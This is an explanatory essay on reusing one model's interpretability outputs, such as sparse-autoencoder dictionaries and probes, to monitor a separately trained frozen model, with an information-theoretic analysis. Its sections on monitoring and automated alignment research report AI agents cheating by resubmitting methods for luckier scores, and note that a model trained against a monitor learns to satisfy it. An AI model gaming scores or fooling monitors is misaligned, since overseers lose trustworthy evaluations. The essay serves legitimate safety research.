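# Using interpretability outputs from one model to monitor or constrain a separately trained model

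## How one model's interpretability results can serve a second model

Interpretability research examines a neural network's internals, not just its outputs, to find out what the network has learned and why it behaves as it does. It produces reusable results, such as a dictionary of the concepts a network represents, a small classifier that detects one property from the network's internal state, or a written description of what that state encodes. Researchers mostly apply these results to the network they came from. It is less clear whether they are useful for another network that other people trained on different data. This matters because developers replace their models often and interpretability work is slow.

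Suppose a research group uses a tool called a sparse autoencoder to build a dictionary of language model A's internal concepts. A bank runs its customer-service assistant on a different model, B. The bank will not change B's weights (the numbers set during training), perhaps because any change would mean repeating its safety tests. It wants to know when a customer sends B something unlike anything the assistant was prepared for, and when B's answers go wrong. Nobody has built a dictionary for B, so the question is whether the bank can use A's.

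We call the group, together with its model and tools, the *research system*. The dictionary it hands over is an *artefact*, and the *downstream system* is whatever uses the artefact. Here that is a small detector that the bank puts beside B, but in other arrangements it is B itself. A system is *fixed*, or frozen, if its weights do not change after the artefact arrives.

### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

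A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the *activation*. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) uses models whose activations range from 2,048 numbers per layer to 4,096 or more. A single number in an activation seldom has a clear meaning, because it often changes in response to several unrelated things.

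The oldest common tool for reading activations is the *probe*, a small classifier that takes an activation as input. In its simplest form, it computes a weighted sum of the entries of the activation $h$ and converts it to a probability, $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ requires labeled examples, such as a few hundred conversations marked safe or unsafe. A probe that works shows that the activation contains the information, which may be enough for a monitor, but it does not show that the model uses that information.

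A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, much smaller network that learns to rebuild activations out of a few entries of a large dictionary. The version that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat as canonical has two parts. An encoder turns the activation into a list of strengths $z$, one for each dictionary entry, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation $\hat h$:

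$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the dictionary is a *feature*: it has a direction in activation space, which is one column of $W_{dec}$, and a strength on each input, which is one entry of $z$. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a charge for using many features:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

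The second term adds up the strengths, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this sum. Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but that number has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. The penalty on strengths also pushes them down where a feature is plainly present. *Top-k* SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest strengths on each input.

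A toy example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary holds three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The offsets are zero, and the encoder scores each feature by its dot product with the activation. For $h = (3, 4.5)$ the scores are 3, 4.5 and 5.4. With $k = 1$ only the third feature stays active, the decoder returns 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32), and the squared error is 0.09. The other two features together would reconstruct $h$ exactly, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ their penalised loss is 0 + 0.75 = 0.75, higher than the single feature's 0.09 + 0.54 = 0.63. For $h = (-2, 1)$ the scores are −2, 1 and −0.4, the best single feature gives (0, 1), and the squared error is 4. An error that large suggests that the SAE's training data lacked this kind of activation, so a detector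 for unfamiliar inputs can use reconstruction error as one of its signals.

A feature starts out as an unnamed number. To name it, researchers usually show a language model some texts on which the feature is strong and some on which it is inactive, and ask it how they differ. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, distinguish the *feature*, a numerical value, from the *concept*, a quality that a person can state in words and that may or may not match the feature well. They also argue that sparse autoencoders are useful when nobody can name the concept in advance. For a known concept, simpler tools such as a probe have often done better in large comparisons. This is mildly encouraging for the bank's first wish, since the bank cannot list in advance the unfamiliar things that customers will send.

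### Unfamiliar inputs and how to score a detector

An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Researchers distinguish *semantic shift*, which introduces new kinds of content, from *covariate shift*, which presents familiar content in a new form. A customer who asks the bank's assistant about the dose of a heart drug is an example of semantic shift. A customer who reports a lost card in Portuguese, or through a poor speech-to-text program, is an example of covariate shift. If $x$ is the input and $y$ is its category, covariate shift changes $p(x)$ and leaves $p(y \mid x)$ unchanged, while semantic shift introduces values of $y$ that the training data never contained. The bank would want a person to look at the heart drug question but would want B to answer the lost card report, so a detector that flags every change of form would be nearly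 useless to the bank, however sensitive it is.

"The training data" is also ambiguous when there are two models, because A's SAE, B and the bank's detector were each trained on different data. If a message is typical of B's training data but poorly covered by A's SAE dictionary, it can set off an alarm that reveals something about A and very little about B.

Tests of such detectors often use two measures. One is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Suppose a detector of unfamiliar messages gives two unfamiliar messages scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two familiar ones 0.5 and 0.1. The unfamiliar message scores higher in three of the four unfamiliar-familiar pairs, so the AUROC is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

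The AUROC summarises how well a detector ranks inputs, but it doesn't specify the score at which the alarm should go off. The *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless or familiar inputs that the detector flags, depends on that threshold. With a threshold of 0.45, the detector in the example catches one of the two unfamiliar messages but also flags one of the two familiar ones, a false-positive rate of 50%. Low rates matter because familiar inputs are much more common than unfamiliar ones. At a rate of 10%, which some studies use as their reference point, a service with a million ordinary messages a day would produce 100,000 false alarms, even if the detector had a respectable AUROC.

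### Three ways to connect the systems

The bank could feed the customer's message, or B's reply, to A as plain text and look at which of A's features become active. This requires only the text, so it works even if the bank rents B from a provider and never sees its internals. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a general tool that works this way in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. Their "reader model" is Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with an SAE of 65,536 features that Goodfire had trained on the model's 50th layer. For each document, they record each feature's highest activation on any token, which gives one vector per document with a concept attached to nearly every entry. They then compared Grok-4's answers with those of nine other frontier models and found that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often, by 20 percentage points. In their comparisons, finding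 such differences with language models alone cost two to eight times as much.

The test resembles the bank's situation because the reader model was fixed and had no part in making the texts, although the test was meant to describe collections of text, not to raise alarms in real time. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features, and they suggest that the gap may exist because Goodfire had removed many harmful ones before release. This would worry a safety team, since a borrowed dictionary may lack the entries a monitor needs.

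A more basic limit is that A's features describe how A processes the text. If B computes something and does not write it down, A cannot recover it by reading the text. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) also notes that the usefulness of SAE features in a classifier does not establish what the original model computes. These limits are acceptable if the bank only wants to sort messages, but not if it wants to know whether B is hiding something.

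To get at B's own computation, the bank has to translate B's activations into coordinates that A's artefact can use. For this it needs to read B's activations, which means running B on its own hardware or having the provider's help, but it does not need to change B. Handing the numbers over as they are fails, because two models can differ in the number of layers and the length of their activations, and even where the lengths agree the axes do not. One remedy is to fit a translator for each pair of models. Bakker and Louizos avoid that step with *relative representations*. They choose a set of shared example texts, the anchors, run them through both models, and describe every new input by its angle to each anchor:

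$$r(x) = \big[\,s(h(x), h(a_1)),\ \dots,\ s(h(x), h(a_k))\,\big], \qquad s(u,v) = \arccos\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

With 300 anchors, every input in every model becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the model's size. If B's activation space were a rotated copy of A's, the angles would be the same even though the raw coordinates would differ. In their main version, Bakker and Louizos join the activations of all layers into one vector before measuring the angles, so they don't have to match B's layers to A's. They train a probe on A's angles, freeze it and apply it to B's. Setting up B takes one pass over the anchor texts, with no labels from B and no further training.

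Whether any such translation can work depends on how similar separately trained models are internally. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak claim, that models arrive at similar algorithms and recurring patterns, from a strong claim, that their representations converge. They find decent support for the weak claim. The strong claim would let detailed findings transfer between models more easily, but the evidence for it comes mostly from similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile.

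The last option is to send B's side only the research system's conclusions, such as labels, without the features behind them. For example, the group labels ten thousand texts by whether A's "financial fraud" feature fires, and the bank trains a probe to predict those labels from B's activations. Bakker and Louizos do something similar with a safety classifier instead of a feature. Llama-Guard-3-8B labels prompts and completions as safe or unsafe, and a probe learns to predict the label from the monitored model's activations. This method requires text to label, and also B's activations if the detector is to work on B's internals.

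An *explainer model* turns an activation into sentences, which a downstream language model can take in its prompt without any additional training. Developers usually start an explainer from a copy of the model whose activations it will describe. Barez and colleagues report that this tends to work better than starting from a different model, which is a reason for caution about using explainers across models.

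Using A's features as rewards requires the most access, because the developer scores B's outputs with those features and then trains B to raise the score. The bank in the example has no right to train B, so it cannot use this method. *Features as Rewards* (2026) proposes something similar, using interpretability as a source of supervision for open-ended tasks. Training B this way also makes it adapt to the artefact that is supposed to monitor it.

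### When the research system is itself an AI

AI systems already do much of the work of interpreting models, if only because no team of people can read through a dictionary of a hundred thousand features. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI agents do this work without help. An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text, and must find the best feature for it among 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B-IT, Google's nine-billion-parameter model. It writes its own test sentences and compares candidates. Across 20 concepts and 10 agents, the best agent scored 92.91 out of 100 for picking features that respond to the concept and not to look-alikes, while features chosen by human experts scored 98.92. The score is a rescaled AUROC, and 92.91 corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 96%. When the chosen features were used to steer the model's output towards the concept,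 the best agent scored only 31.47, against the experts' 57.75. Monitoring a model requires selective features, but constraining it by acting on its features also requires effective steering, at which the agents were much weaker.

An agent's work is itself hard to check. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared an agent's explanations with published human ones on six tasks, and found signs that the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, had memorised at least one of the published answers and could guess others from superficial cues. A talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise argues that agents can run the experiments and that the hard part is now reviewing and trusting their work.

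In the 2025 post *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, Jacob Pfau argues that AI systems will probably automate interpretability research because a program, rather than a human reviewer, can verify progress in it. Pfau uses "interpretability" broadly, for "any white-box method which improves over behavioural baselines", where white-box means having access to the model's internals. Other AI safety problems, such as making a system accept correction or studying whether it seeks power, have no score that anyone can specify in advance, and Pfau does not extend the argument to them.

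The proposed set-up has three models, of which M is the one under study. M1, the research agent, develops an interpretability method and applies it to M, which produces a reusable representation of M, "comparable to training an SAE". M2, the execution agent, then works on prediction tasks that M1 has never seen, once with the representation and once without. M1's reward depends on how much the representation improves M2's accuracy and how much computing time it saves. Pfau includes the time saved because M2 could probably solve the tasks without the representation if it had enough time, in which case a reward based only on accuracy would give the method no credit.

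The tasks must take a lot of work to answer by watching M's behaviour but little work to check, and knowing M's internals should in principle make them faster to answer. Examples are estimating how well M could perform with the best possible prompting and predicting which of several training samples would improve M the most. Pfau thinks about 25 tasks would be enough. Another AI model's verdicts should not serve as the target, because an optimiser would learn that model's biases.

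Pfau thinks the most likely result of such a search, at 35%, is the discovery of new structures that account for much of the network's performance. Pfau gives a 25% chance to a collection of task-specific tools that offer no systematic insight, 15% to methods that win on every task by pure optimisation without interpretability, and 5% to a full decompilation of the network. The remaining 20% covers any other outcome.

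In the post, Pfau distinguishes two downstream uses. The first is to apply the discovered method directly to a new safety task, which must be a function of the model's inputs and outputs, like the training tasks. The second is to use only the representation for something else, and Pfau writes that judging whether this will work is much like asking whether to expect transfer learning. Transfer looks promising for telling deliberate underperformance from honest failure, because the structures that matter for drawing out a model's abilities probably overlap with the ones needed here, and existing anomaly detectors could run on them. It is doubtful that the representation would help detect a model scheming towards a goal far longer in range than any input used in the search, since nothing in the search would have rewarded representing such goals.

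The work described so far consists of arguments, but *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) tested a related idea at a substantial scale. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each took one failure, such as deception or giving in to jailbreaks, and looked for ways to train it out of an open model of two to seven billion parameters. Each attempt got about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks and rejected it if general ability had dropped significantly. The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also produced gains on models up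 to 4.7 times larger.

The agents also outscored ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The comparison favors the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after a test, and the agents' score is the best of about 150 tries. In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the somewhat stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version.

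The report is indirect evidence for the bank's problem, because the agents did post-training rather than interpretability and changed the weights of the models they worked on. Interpretability was used mainly in the jailbreak fixes, which combined safety training with edits to a direction in activation space that earlier researchers had linked to refusals. The report does support the premise that Pfau needs, that AI agents make steady progress where a program can score them. It also shows that the choice of score matters a lot, since the result did not generalise when the agents optimised a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Most of it was resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, and none of the cheating attempts became a reported method.

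### Capacity and joint training

A commenter on Pfau's post identified a weakness in the scheme. The execution agent, M2, stays fixed but must make sense of whatever M1 invents, and SAEs do not solve OOD detection by themselves. The commenter asked whether M2's complexity should therefore be limited. Pfau replied that it does matter that M2 is static. The representation must be usable by a fixed M2 that has not learned the representation's structure in its own weights. Pfau also conceded that M2 should probably be allowed some limited queries to M, because the scheme might otherwise be too static.

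Model A's features are a function of the text, so if the bank's detector is large enough and sees the same text, it could in principle learn them itself. The dictionary would then save it effort but give it no new information. A very small detector can't learn the features itself, so it has more to gain from being given them. But it may also be too simple to combine them, or to distinguish a feature that fires because the topic is new from one that fires because the customer wrote in Portuguese. How useful the dictionary is therefore depends on the *capacity* of the system that uses it, meaning the range of functions that system can compute or learn with the data and computing time it has.

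It also depends on whether any two of the parties are trained jointly and so adapt to each other. In Pfau's scheme, M2 is fixed but M1 learns from M2's results, and over many rounds M1's representations would come to suit M2 in particular. If a developer rewards B for what A's features show, B adapts instead, with the known danger that a model trained against a monitor learns to satisfy the monitor. The bank has neither the benefit nor the danger, because the research group finished its dictionary before anyone there had heard of B, and B will stay as it is. Only the small detector between them can still learn.

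## What a limited system can gain from features it did not compute

The bank's detector already receives the customer's message, and the features from model A's dictionary are computed from that same text, so it is fair to ask how they could add anything. Information theory makes this objection precise.

### The data-processing inequality

Let $X$ be the input, here a message, and let $Y$ be what the detector has to predict, such as whether the message reports a fraud. The *entropy* $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$ measures the uncertainty about $Y$ in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $X$. The difference between the two is the *mutual information*, $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$, Claude Shannon's measure of how much $X$ reveals about $Y$. For any function $f$, the *data-processing inequality* holds:

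$$I(f(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

Anyone who has the text $X$ can compute the feature $f(X)$, so the best possible prediction of $Y$ from $f(X)$ cannot beat the best possible prediction from $X$. Supplying both does not help either, because $I(X, f(X);Y) = I(X;Y)$, which means the feature adds no information about $Y$ beyond what is in the text.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the inequality to BERT, an early language model from Google. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, which they consider a mild assumption, the sentence can be recovered from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same argument applies to B's activations, which are a function of the message because B's weights are fixed. Taken at face value, the objection therefore counts against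 every monitor that reads a model's internals, even one built for that model. This conclusion is so broad that the objection is probably incomplete.

In *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, a review of machine learning in physics, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) accept that transformed copies of existing data cannot supply new evidence. But they say such copies still help in training, because they expose a learner to information that was only implicit and hard to learn.

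### Usable information

Mutual information ignores how much computation it takes to extract information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* with a message encrypted with RSA, a common public-key cipher. With unlimited computation anyone could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with any label. But a person or program with limited computation can use only the plain version to sort the messages.

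Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a *predictive family* $\mathcal V$, the set of prediction rules that a given system could adopt. Each rule $f$ takes an input $x$, or an empty input $\varnothing$, and returns a probability for every possible value of $Y$. The probability it gives to the value $y$ is $f[x](y)$. The *predictive V-entropy* is the lowest average penalty within the family's reach, with the input and without it:

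$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb E$ is the average over inputs and targets as they really occur, and $\inf$ is the lowest value that the rules reach or come arbitrarily close to. The penalty is 0 for a rule that is certain of the true answer, 1 bit for a rule that gives it a probability of one half, and about 3.3 bits at one tenth. *V-information* is the drop in penalty that the input makes possible:

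$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

The arrow shows the direction of prediction, which matters because predicting $Y$ from $X$ can be easy even when predicting $X$ from $Y$ is hard. Xu and colleagues also require *optional ignorance*, which means that if any rule in the family can make a prediction, the family must also contain a rule that makes that same prediction for every input. An extra input then can't make the best available prediction worse, so V-information is never negative. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible rule, V-information equals mutual information.

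With a smaller family the data-processing inequality can fail. Let $t$ be the decryption and $\mathcal V$ a family of ordinary text classifiers. Then $I_{\mathcal V}(t(X) \to Y) > I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) \approx 0$. A classifier that receives $t(x)$ amounts to the combined rule "decrypt, then classify", which lies outside $\mathcal V$. Doing the first step on the classifier's behalf enlarges the set of rules it can carry out. In this sense computation creates usable information, and a feature from A can do the same for the bank's detector. The value of a feature $Z$ to a detector that already has the text is the further drop in penalty:

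$$\Delta_{\mathcal V} = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X, Z)$$

### The parity of twenty bits

A small example shows when $\Delta_{\mathcal V}$ is large and when it is zero. The input is 20 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the target is their *parity*, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Both parities are equally likely, so a predictor without the input has a loss of 1 bit.

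We start with a linear predictor, which has the same form as a simple probe, $p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$. Let $s$ be $+1$ for odd and $-1$ for even, and let $m = s\,(w \cdot x + b)$ be the margin, which is positive when the predictor favors the correct parity. The penalty is $\log_2(1 + e^{-m})$. Both parities remain equally likely when any single bit is known, so $s$ is uncorrelated with every bit, and the average margin is zero whatever the weights are. Because the penalty is a convex function of $m$, its average is at least its value at the average margin, $\log_2(1 + e^0) = 1$ bit, so no choice of weights beats guessing. The linear predictor therefore has 0 bits of V-information about the parity, although the input determines the parity completely.

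Now we add one feature $z$ that equals the parity. The predictor can ignore the 20 bits and use $p = \sigma(2cz - c)$, which gives the true answer a probability of $\sigma(c)$. At $c = 10$ the penalty is below 0.0001 bits, and it approaches zero as $c$ grows. The feature therefore raises V-information from 0 to 1 bit.

A network with one hidden layer of 20 ReLU units can compute the parity from the raw input. It sums the bits to get a count $n$, then computes the zigzag $\mathrm{ReLU}(n) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n-2) - \dots$, which is 1 at every odd count and 0 at every even one. Because this network already has 1 bit of V-information from the raw input, it gains none from the feature that gave the linear predictor 1 bit.

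The value of an artefact can also rise before it falls as the downstream system's capacity grows. Suppose the research system supplies two features, the parity of the first ten bits and the parity of the last ten. Neither is correlated with the target, so the linear predictor still gains nothing. A network with two hidden units does gain, because it can combine the two features but is too small to compute the parity of 20 raw bits. The 20-unit network again gains nothing, because it can compute that parity itself. An artefact is most useful to a downstream system that has enough capacity to use it but not enough to compute a substitute. If the system is large enough and has found the best rule in its family, the value of any feature computed from its own input can drop to zero.

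### Computation and training data

V-entropy assumes that the system "has found the best rule", which is a demanding condition. A real detector has to learn its rule from labelled examples, and an artefact may carry over what the research system learned from data that the detector never received.

To illustrate this second source of gain, suppose the target is the parity of a subset of the 20 bits, and the downstream system isn't told which subset. The system can compute all $2^{20}$ (about a million) candidate parities, but it has only ten labelled examples. Each example typically rules out half of the remaining candidates, so about a thousand are left after ten. On nearly every new input, half of these predict odd and half predict even, so the system still has to guess, and more capacity wouldn't help.

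A research system trained on thousands of examples can supply the parity of the right subset as a feature. An unrelated feature would match all ten labels by luck about once in a thousand tries, so matching all ten is enough to make this feature credible. With 25 examples, the large system could usually work out the subset by elimination, and the feature would lose its value.

The benefit depends on receiving one feature or a few. If the research system provides a dictionary of 65,536 unrelated yes/no features, including the right one, about 64 of the wrong ones will also match all ten labels.

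Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, offer a measure that takes account of limited data. Their *Bayesian mutual information* compares the penalties of a predictor that has learned from a particular set $d_N$ of $N$ labelled examples, with and without a representation $R$:

$$I_\theta(R \to Y \mid d_N) = H_\theta(Y \mid d_N) - H_\theta(Y \mid R, d_N)$$

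The subscript $\theta$ stands for the predictor's parameters, including its assumptions before it has any data. As $N$ grows without limit, the measure approaches V-information under certain regularity conditions. For smaller $N$, processing the input can raise the measure, which can also be negative. In the two-class version of the example, a predictor assigns a probability of 2/3 to a feature agreeing with the target, but the feature is an unrelated coin toss. The average penalty is $\tfrac12\log_2 3 + \tfrac12\log_2 1.5 = 1.085$ bits, compared with 1 bit for ignoring the feature.

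Pimentel and Cotterell tested the idea on grammar in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. They trained probes on vectors from fixed language models, using between one labelled example and a whole corpus. In English part-of-speech tagging, random word vectors slowly came close to the trained vectors of fastText, an older tool that gives each word a single vector, as one would expect if the trained vectors mainly reduced the amount of data the probe needed. When labels for grammatical relations were scarce, fastText vectors helped, but vectors from BERT and its relatives did worse than no vectors because their many dimensions let the probe overfit. The experiments did not involve a monitor or an SAE, so they bear on the bank only indirectly. Still, a detector with 200 labelled messages and a dictionary of 65,536 features runs a similar risk of overfitting.

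### The dispute over probe capacity

When a detector does well with A's features, the features may already encode the answer, or the detector may have computed it from them. Researchers who look for grammar in language models have debated the same question, because a large probe with enough data could learn almost any task from vectors that identify the words.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), whose proposal Pimentel and colleagues describe, introduced *control tasks*. The experimenter gives every word a random label and trains the probe to predict it. Only the word's identity can help predict the label, so accuracy on the control task reflects the probe's own ability to memorise. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control may be mostly memorising, while scores of 93% and 60% would suggest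 that more of its success comes from the representation. The bank could run the same check by giving messages random labels according to their first word and testing whether the detector learns those labels as well as the real ones.

Pimentel and colleagues rejected the either-or. If $q$ is the probe's predicted distribution, its penalty gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

$$I(Y;R) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid R)$$

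The probe gives a lower bound on the information a representation carries about a label, and this bound falls short by the amount that the probe's predictions differ from the true probabilities. "Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" therefore recommends the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. The paper draws no distinction between learning the task and finding the answer in the representation. Success then can't be credited to the probe or the representation alone, and a perfect probe would reveal only how far the text determines the label. The paper also objects that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selecting for selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

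Pimentel and colleagues use a *control function* as their baseline. It removes some information from the representation, for instance by replacing the vector for a word in context with a vector for the word alone. The gain over that baseline was small. At part-of-speech tagging, multilingual BERT beat fastText vectors in only five of eleven languages, by less than 9%. For grammatical relations, it beat them in all eleven, by at most about 12%. In Turkish, the estimated gain on tagging was −4.2%. The data-processing inequality means a true gain cannot be negative, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimate to limited training data. They conclude that the field needs a rigorous definition of how easily a probe can extract information.

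In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defended the distinction between a probe that succeeds because the representation is rich and one that succeeds because it learned the task. They also found that control tasks and control functions have identical errors, apart from irrelevant terms. The two usually favour the same probes in practice, so the dispute is more about how to interpret a probe's success than about which probe to use.

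Voita and Titov (2020) divide the credit by *description length*. In the version that Pimentel and Cotterell summarise, one counts the bits needed to send all the labels to a receiver who already has the inputs. Each label costs $-\log_2$ of the probability that a probe trained on the earlier labels gives it. A representation that makes the task easy lets the probe learn after a few labels, and the total stays small. The subset-parity example gives these totals for 1,000 labels, if each system starts out giving even odds to the rule "the label equals the feature":

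| Downstream system | Without the feature | With the feature | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear predictor | about 1,000 bits | at most 1 bit | about 999 bits |
| System that can compute every subset parity | 20 bits | at most 1 bit | about 19 bits |

The capable system needs 20 bits because that is what it takes to name one of $2^{20}$ subsets. This accounting attributes the reduction in description length to the artefact and the remaining length to the downstream system's own learning. The reduction attributed to the same artefact varies greatly with the system that receives it. Pimentel and Cotterell object that description length keeps growing with dataset size, whereas Bayesian mutual information converges to a limit.

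Comparing the same detector with and without the features, on the same number of labelled messages, matters more to the bank than selectivity. If the bank later switches to a smaller detector, it also matters whether the earlier success came from the features or from the old detector's capacity, because success that came from capacity won't carry over. Experiments are needed to determine how much probe size matters in practice.

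### Epiplexity

A system can be large enough to hold a rule and have enough examples to identify it, and still fail to find it in any affordable amount of training. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes this cost into account. For data $X$ and a time limit $T$, they look for the program that gives the shortest total description:

$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal P_T} \Big\{ |P| + \mathbb E\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big] \Big\}$$

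$\mathcal P_T$ is the set of programs that run within the time limit, $|P|$ is a program's length in bits, and $P(X)$ is the probability it gives to the data. The length of the winning program, $S_T(X) = |P^\star|$, is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure an observer with this much time can extract. The second term, evaluated for the winning program, is the *time-bounded entropy* $H_T(X)$, the part that still looks random to that observer. In a conditional version, the program predicts $Y$ from $X$, so one can compare results with and without a feature.

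Suppose the subset-parity example has 1,000 labelled inputs. If the time limit is too short for combining the bits, the best program is a tiny one that treats every label as a coin toss, so epiplexity is close to zero and time-bounded entropy is 1,000 bits. With more time, the best program uses about 20 bits to name the subset, plus a fixed amount for the parity routine, and time-bounded entropy falls to zero. If the feature is supplied, a short program that copies it predicts every label under either time limit.

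V-information limits the computation used to make a prediction but not the computation used to find the best prediction rule. Finzi and colleagues put a single bound on both. A program must contain either its learned weights, which make it long, or the training procedure that produces them, which takes time to run. They cite Ran Raz's 2018 proof that a learner needs exponentially many examples to learn a parity if its memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of bits. A downstream system may therefore benefit from being given the parity as a feature even if its family of rules already includes one that computes it, in which case the feature's value measured by V-information is zero.

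Their experiments with cellular automata, rows of cells that update by a fixed rule, show that what a model gains from a supplied feature depends on the calculation that produced it. They ran three rules for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models learned rule 15 almost at once and made no progress on rule 30. They kept improving on rule 54, whose data had high epiplexity. If a task depended on the last row, supplying that row would save a model very little work under rule 15, but would be the only practical way for the model to get it under rule 30.

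It is less clear how to use epiplexity to choose features. The simplest way to estimate it is to measure the area under a model's training-loss curve and above its final loss. This estimate is not rigorous, and the rigorous alternative typically takes two to ten times as long. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method naturally gives a differentiable signal that takes little compute for each training batch, so a research system could not easily train its features to score well.

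Epiplexity also measures the amount of structure regardless of what that structure is about. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with the final position before the moves, an order that had higher epiplexity than the usual one. These models were better at evaluating positions but no better at solving puzzles. A dictionary could likewise be rich in structure without helping the bank with unfamiliar messages.

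### Retrained and fixed systems

V-information describes a system that can adapt to what it receives. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, estimate it by training two models, one with the real inputs and one with an empty string in place of each input, and comparing their penalties on held-out examples. They note that most neural networks easily meet the definition of a predictive family, as long as training freezes no parameters. The bank can estimate $\Delta_{\mathcal V}$ for its detector in a similar way, by training it once on the text alone and once on the text with A's features.

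Such an estimate takes a fair amount of data. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, an estimate $\hat I_{\mathcal V}$ from $N$ examples satisfies

$$\big|I_{\mathcal V} - \hat I_{\mathcal V}\big| \le 4\,\mathfrak R_N + 2B\sqrt{\tfrac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

$\mathfrak R_N$ grows with the richness of the family, and $B$ is the largest absolute value a log-probability can take. With natural logarithms, $B = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term alone is 1.04 nats for 200 examples, which exceeds the maximum of 0.69 nats that a yes/no label can carry. With 20,000 examples, the term drops to 0.10 nats. The bound is a worst case, and real errors are often smaller.

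The method of Ethayarajh and colleagues also assumes that the training and measurement examples come from the same distribution. Unfamiliar messages violate this assumption by definition, so a large gain on familiar messages does not guarantee that the detector will catch unfamiliar ones.

A fixed system has a single rule, $f_0$, and nothing left to optimise. What it gains from a feature is the difference between two penalties that it actually pays:

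$$G(f_0) = \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f_0[X](Y)\big] - \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f_0[X,Z](Y)\big]$$

This difference can be negative because $f_0$ may have no way to ignore the extra input. In the parity example, a fixed linear predictor with 20 inputs cannot accept a twenty-first, so it gains nothing from a feature that would give a retrained version a full bit. If the predictor can accept the feature and uses the rule $\sigma(2z - 1)$, which treats 1 as odd, its loss is 0.45 bits per prediction. If the research system instead uses 1 for even, the loss is 1.89 bits, almost twice the loss from guessing, although the feature is just as informative.

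B is fixed and accepts text, so the bank cannot give it a list of 65,536 feature strengths. The bank could instead add a sentence to the prompt saying that the message activates a feature labelled "financial fraud", though this would leave out whatever the label fails to capture about the feature. Whether B's answers improve depends on how B already responds to such sentences.

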